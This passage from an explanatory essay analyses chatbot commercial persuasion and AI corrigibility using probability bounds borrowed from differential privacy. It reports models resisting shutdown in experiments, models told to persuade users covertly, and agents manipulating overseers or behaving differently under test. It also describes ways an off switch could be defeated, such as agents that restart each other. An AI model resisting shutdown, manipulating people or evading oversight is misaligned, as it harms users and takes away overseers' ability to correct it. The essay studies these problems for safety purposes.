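Exploitation was harder to recognise than pushing. The two language models that labelled the replies had an agreement score (1 is perfect) of 0.85 for pushes but only 0.60 for exploitation. The sponsor bound doesn't require recognising exploitation, because it limits any change in the replies that depends on who pays.

### Persuasion trials as audits

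An auditor who can change the sponsor can test whether the replies change without involving any users. The result depends on which conversations the auditor tries. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding one short prompt from the user reduced sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open models. The auditor should therefore also test conversations without such a prompt.

A trial with people tests whether what they see, including rankings and labels, changes their choices. The auditor assigns people or sponsors at random and compares the results, instead of rerunning a conversation with the same person.

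In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

If the list of sponsored books had no effect on people's choices, they would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. If changing the list can multiply the probability of any choice by at most e^ε, they would do so at most e^ε · 20% of the time. Each result therefore gives a lower limit on ε. The limits here use the lower end of the 95% confidence interval:

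| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Lower limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 0 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 0.12 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 1.04 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 0.59 |

The difference between the labelled and unlabelled persuasion conditions was not statistically significant, so disclosure did little to protect participants. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. But Salvi and colleagues had told the models to persuade, so these figures show what a company could do with such models, not how existing services behave.

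The trial also measured influence better than harm. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. After participants learned which books had sponsors, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and 1.2 points in the search condition.

Jiang and colleagues describe a trial by Sabour and co-authors in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, though they still rated the advisers as helpful. Under an ε-bound, the probabilities of choosing and of not choosing an option can each change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the odds can change by at most e^(2ε). A fivefold rise therefore implies an ε of at least 0.80, and an eightfold rise at least 1.04, ignoring sampling error.

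Trials can also vary what the system knows about the person, in which case the protected input would be that information instead of the sponsor. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 debate experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents, and more persuasive when it had personal information about the other debater. They also cite a 2026 study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and co-authors, which found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

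Testing claims of small ε requires large trials. If Alba's payment raises the share of users who choose its laptop from 50% to 60%, a trial with 2,000 users in each group can refute a claim of ε = 0.1. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51%, about the most that ε = 0.02 allows, would take roughly 40,000 users in each group. Even a trial that large could miss a violation if opposite effects on different users cancelled out.

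## Corrigibility

An AI system could also manipulate the people who decide whether to switch it off. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to act against them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that most goals give a capable agent a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of its current goal if someone stops it or changes that goal. They study an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions:

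1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

A broader, informal list adds that the agent should not deceive its programmers and should repair or report broken safety measures.

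### Insensitivity and sensitivity

Conditions 2 and 3 tell the agent to leave the decision about shutdown alone. An inequality like the one in differential privacy can express something similar. Let a be any action open to the agent and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. Require

Pr[request | a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[request | ā],

and the same with a and ā swapped. Suppose the overseers would request shutdown 20% of the time if the agent did nothing. With ε = 0.1, the agent could lower that only to about 18% or raise it to about 22%.

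This bound, adapted for comparison, limits the agent's effects, while Soares and colleagues' conditions limit its incentives. The bound also forbids some good behaviour, because an agent that honestly reports a serious fault in itself makes a request much more likely.

Condition 1, by contrast, requires the output (the agent's behaviour) to change a great deal with the input (whether shutdown is requested). An agent that shuts down 99.9% of the time when asked and 0.1% of the time when not asked has an ε of at least ln 999, about 6.9. Obedience therefore requires a lower limit on ε, whereas a privacy proof sets an upper limit.

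Post-processing preserves a privacy guarantee but can destroy obedience. For example, a script that restarts the agent whenever it stops makes the request useless.

### Utility indifference

An agent that gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for shutting down has a reason to block its shutdown button. If shutting down earns 20 points, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing harm until they do. Penalties for deception don't remove these reasons. Soares and colleagues argue that the agent would still gain by searching for ways to mislead people that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

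Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, makes the two outcomes equally valuable. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. If someone presses the button after action a, the agent gets U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The expected total is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent will give up no utility to change the probability of a press. Once someone has pressed it, f(a) is fixed and the agent can gain utility only by shutting down.

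Soares and colleagues show that this meets the first condition but fails others. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and a minute's extra work would make the machines stop when someone presses the button. The agent won't do the extra work, because f(a) rises to compensate for the loss in U_S when the machines keep running.

The agent also plans as though nobody will press the button, which gives it a reason to have the button pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it assumes the button will stay unpressed and that now happens only on heads.

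*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later version called causal indifference, which evaluates actions as if an outside intervention had set the shutdown button. This gives the agent a reason to prepare its machines for shutdown, but still no reason to keep its overseers properly informed.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and co-authors studied when an agent would have an incentive to defer to a human. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether it acts. Its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the value of the action as a random draw that the human knows and the robot does not.

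Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 70% and −10 with probability 30%. Acting at once is worth 4 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 7, because the human will block the action if it is harmful.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 7 − 10p, so the robot should wait only if p is below 30%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait only if p is below 1%. The robot's deference therefore depends on its doubts about the action, and a programming mistake could remove them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which the robot loses its incentive to obey because its model of human values is wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

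### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define human control by what the agent does and what results. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: Pr[shutdown | do(request)] = 1, where shutdown includes any agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the human's information, continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down.
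- Caution: the expected value of shutting the agent down is never negative.

"Do" means that someone intervenes to make the request, just as the clerk intervenes to change Ada's survey entry. Without the "do", an agent could count as obedient by ensuring that nobody ever made the request. Caution stops an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Such an agent provably benefits the human on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has non-negative value.

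The definition describes an agent and a human together, so the same agent may qualify with an attentive overseer and fail with a distracted one. It doesn't refer to intentions, which makes it easier to test but also allows some manipulation. An agent could manipulate its overseer into giving it more computing power and still qualify if the overall result was good, for example because it also cured cancer.

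### Five terms in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a utility function that makes corrigible behaviour optimal, and bounds the chance of failure when an agent learns that function imperfectly. The setting is an off-switch game in which neither side sees everything and the assistant can send the human messages. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

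| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| 2. Switch access | Penalty of up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4. Low impact | Penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable various other goals are |
| 5. Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

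The weights put the goals in order of priority. If B = 1 and the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions. An assistant that waits gets at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and does its task as badly as possible. An assistant that acts without approval gets at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Similar comparisons show that the best policy always waits, tells the truth and avoids any impact penalty, and only then maximises the task term.

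Much of the single-round theorem's conclusion is already in its assumptions. The first term directly rewards waiting, and under the rules of the game the assistant is switched off if the human answers "off". The proof adds that no combination of the other terms can outweigh deference.

The second term is an insensitivity condition because it compares the state of the switch after the assistant's move with a baseline. In the first version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the baseline was a world where nothing changed. The January 2026 workshop version uses the world as it would have developed if the assistant had done nothing, so the assistant isn't penalised when somebody else breaks the switch. It also narrows the original claim from an "implementable" framework to a formal solution for the off-switch game, and adds that this is not a ready-made solution for current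 language models.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant need not be beneficial. If a careless overseer approves everything, the assistant may carry out an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1. Adding vigilance and caution restores Carey and Everitt's guarantee.

### Learning the terms accurately

A real assistant would have to learn these terms from data and would not plan perfectly. For one round, Nayebi proves that

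Pr[failure] ≤ C · (planning error + 4 · model error),

where failure means acting without approval, lying or incurring an impact penalty. C depends on how far the weights exceed the required minimum, and is 3.2 for the weights above. If both errors are 0.002, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%. But the total utility can range from −29 to 17, so an error of 0.002 is about one part in 23,000 of that range.

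The paper's abstract refers to terms learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error for every possible history. If the learned utility is wrong by 20 in one history in a million and correct in the rest, its mean-squared error is only 0.0004, but the theorem's model error is 20 and the bound is meaningless. An assistant that searches for high scores may also favor the rare histories in which the learned utility is too high.

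Nayebi understates the difficulty of the remaining task by describing it as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. Like privacy audits, tests on samples cannot establish a worst-case limit. The truthfulness term also requires a way to tell whether each statement is true. Nayebi suggests checks of factual accuracy such as TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, but these checks cover only the questions asked.

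### Many rounds

In the multi-round version, the assistant can create other agents, and the theorem assumes that they inherit the five terms. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor of γ per round. Over T rounds, the chance of any failure is at most

C′ · (planning error + 4 · model error / (1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C′ plays the role of C. The last factor grows quickly because a mistake in a late round barely affects the discounted total, so even a nearly optimal planner might make it. With γ = 0.05 and only five rounds, this factor is 168,421.

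The proof also works only for small γ, while training for long tasks normally uses values close to 1. It corrects one mistake at a time and assumes that the correction could make every later round as bad as possible, so the gain from the correction must exceed that later loss. The theorem's conditions imply that γ must be below 1/9, a stricter limit than Nayebi's, which is one third at best. Correcting a low-impact failure gains less than α₄, the weight of the low-impact term. The possible later loss is more than 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), because the other three safety weights are all larger than α₄.

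For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. But capping every reward also limits the gain from correcting a mistake, so this proof would still fail when γ is one half or more.

The multi-round guarantee of net benefit is weaker still. It requires the lowest expected task utility in any safe round to be at least B, the highest possible value. Even then, the formula allows no learning or planning error.

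### Checking a modified agent

Someone might overwrite an agent's five terms, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which is the halting problem and is unsolvable.

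Differential privacy faces the same obstacle, and developers avoid it by writing programs that are easy to prove private. They could try to write agents that are easy to prove corrigible, but someone who has hacked an agent has no reason to keep it that way.

A verifier can simulate the agent many times over a fixed number of steps. The agent passes Nayebi's test if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below one quarter, although the definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero. An agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass. The test therefore suits agents and environments without randomness, where a violation happens either in every run or in none. The paper also uses differential privacy here, but only to protect the data involved in the check.

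### Shutdown as the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) deliberately gives up the third condition and proposes an AI whose main goal is to be shut down, with useful work as its second choice. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*.

Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them. Developers make the inner sandbox weak enough that an AI with any dangerous ability could escape it. For example, they could set up a particular public website so that visiting it shuts the AI down. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would visit that site. A less capable AI could not get out and would do its work instead.

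Soares and colleagues' objection is that such an AI may manipulate or threaten people to get them to shut it down. Conitzer's answer is to make escaping the inner sandbox easier than manipulating anyone. An informal theorem concludes that developers will never create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous level of ability:

- some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox
- developers first test an AI between those two levels
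- that AI escapes and presses the button immediately
- developers then stop building stronger ones.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them to show what could go wrong. The last assumption is about people, who might reinforce the inner sandbox and carry on. But developers can add the shutdown goal to other safety methods. It may help even if they overlook one dangerous ability, because another may trigger a shutdown first.

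### A million actions and many agents

If a system violates corrigibility with probability one in a million per action, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in a million actions is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Keeping the total to 1% requires a rate of about one in 100 million. An auditor would need to observe roughly 300 million actions without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. The share of deployments with a violation also depends on whether violations are independent. If the same average rate came from one deployment in 1,000 that committed 1,000 violations, only 0.1% of deployments would have any.

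Advanced composition in differential privacy relies on privacy losses partly cancelling out across analyses. Nothing cancels a refusal to shut down, so the probability of a corrigibility violation accumulates more like δ, which adds up across analyses.

A system made of corrigible parts may also fail to be corrigible. Suppose two agents each obey their own off switch, but each has the job of restarting the other if it stops. Switching off either one then has no lasting effect. The fourth condition doesn't clearly cover this case, since neither agent built the other.

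Limits on influence combine more easily than guarantees of obedience. If each of 100 agents can change the probability of a shutdown request by a factor of at most e^0.01, whatever the others have done, together they can change it by a factor of at most e, which could still reduce a 20% chance of a request to about 7%. Obedience weakens as a request passes along a chain of agents. If each of ten agents passes on 99% of the stop requests it receives, a request gets through all ten only about 90% of the time.

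### What an experiment could refute

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the strength of the case that dangerous AI would resist shutdown. Staying on helps with many individual goals, but an agent may have several goals, and a catastrophe would defeat any that concern human welfare. Thorstad also discusses a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that under six assumptions an agent will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button whenever it prefers one outcome to the other. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences, and Thorstad notes that some natural solutions reject this. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance. Nayebi's assistant, which must ask for approval in every round, illustrates how large that reduction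 could be.

Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have had mixed results. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and co-authors in which 13 models solved maths problems until a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. DeepMind researchers then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the result, and that a single harmless task provides little evidence about catastrophes. Those models date from 2025, so the experiments do not show how later systems would behave.

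Obedience is the easiest condition to refute. An auditor can request shutdown at random moments and count refusals. If a developer's claim of 99.9% compliance were true, 100 requests would produce 5 or more refusals less than one time in ten million.

To test whether the agent influences shutdown requests, the auditor could randomly replace some of its reports to its overseers with neutral reports of the same events. If overseers request shutdown 20% of the time after neutral reports but 10% after the agent's own, then, ignoring sampling error, ε is at least ln 2 (about 0.7). This would refute any claimed bound on influence below ln 2, but it wouldn't prove manipulation, since the agent's reports might have been more informative.

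Vigilance is harder to test because someone has to know when shutting down would have been better. Conditions about incentives are harder still, since an agent that has a reason to resist may never get the chance. A system that recognises tests could also obey every request during testing and then refuse one in real use.
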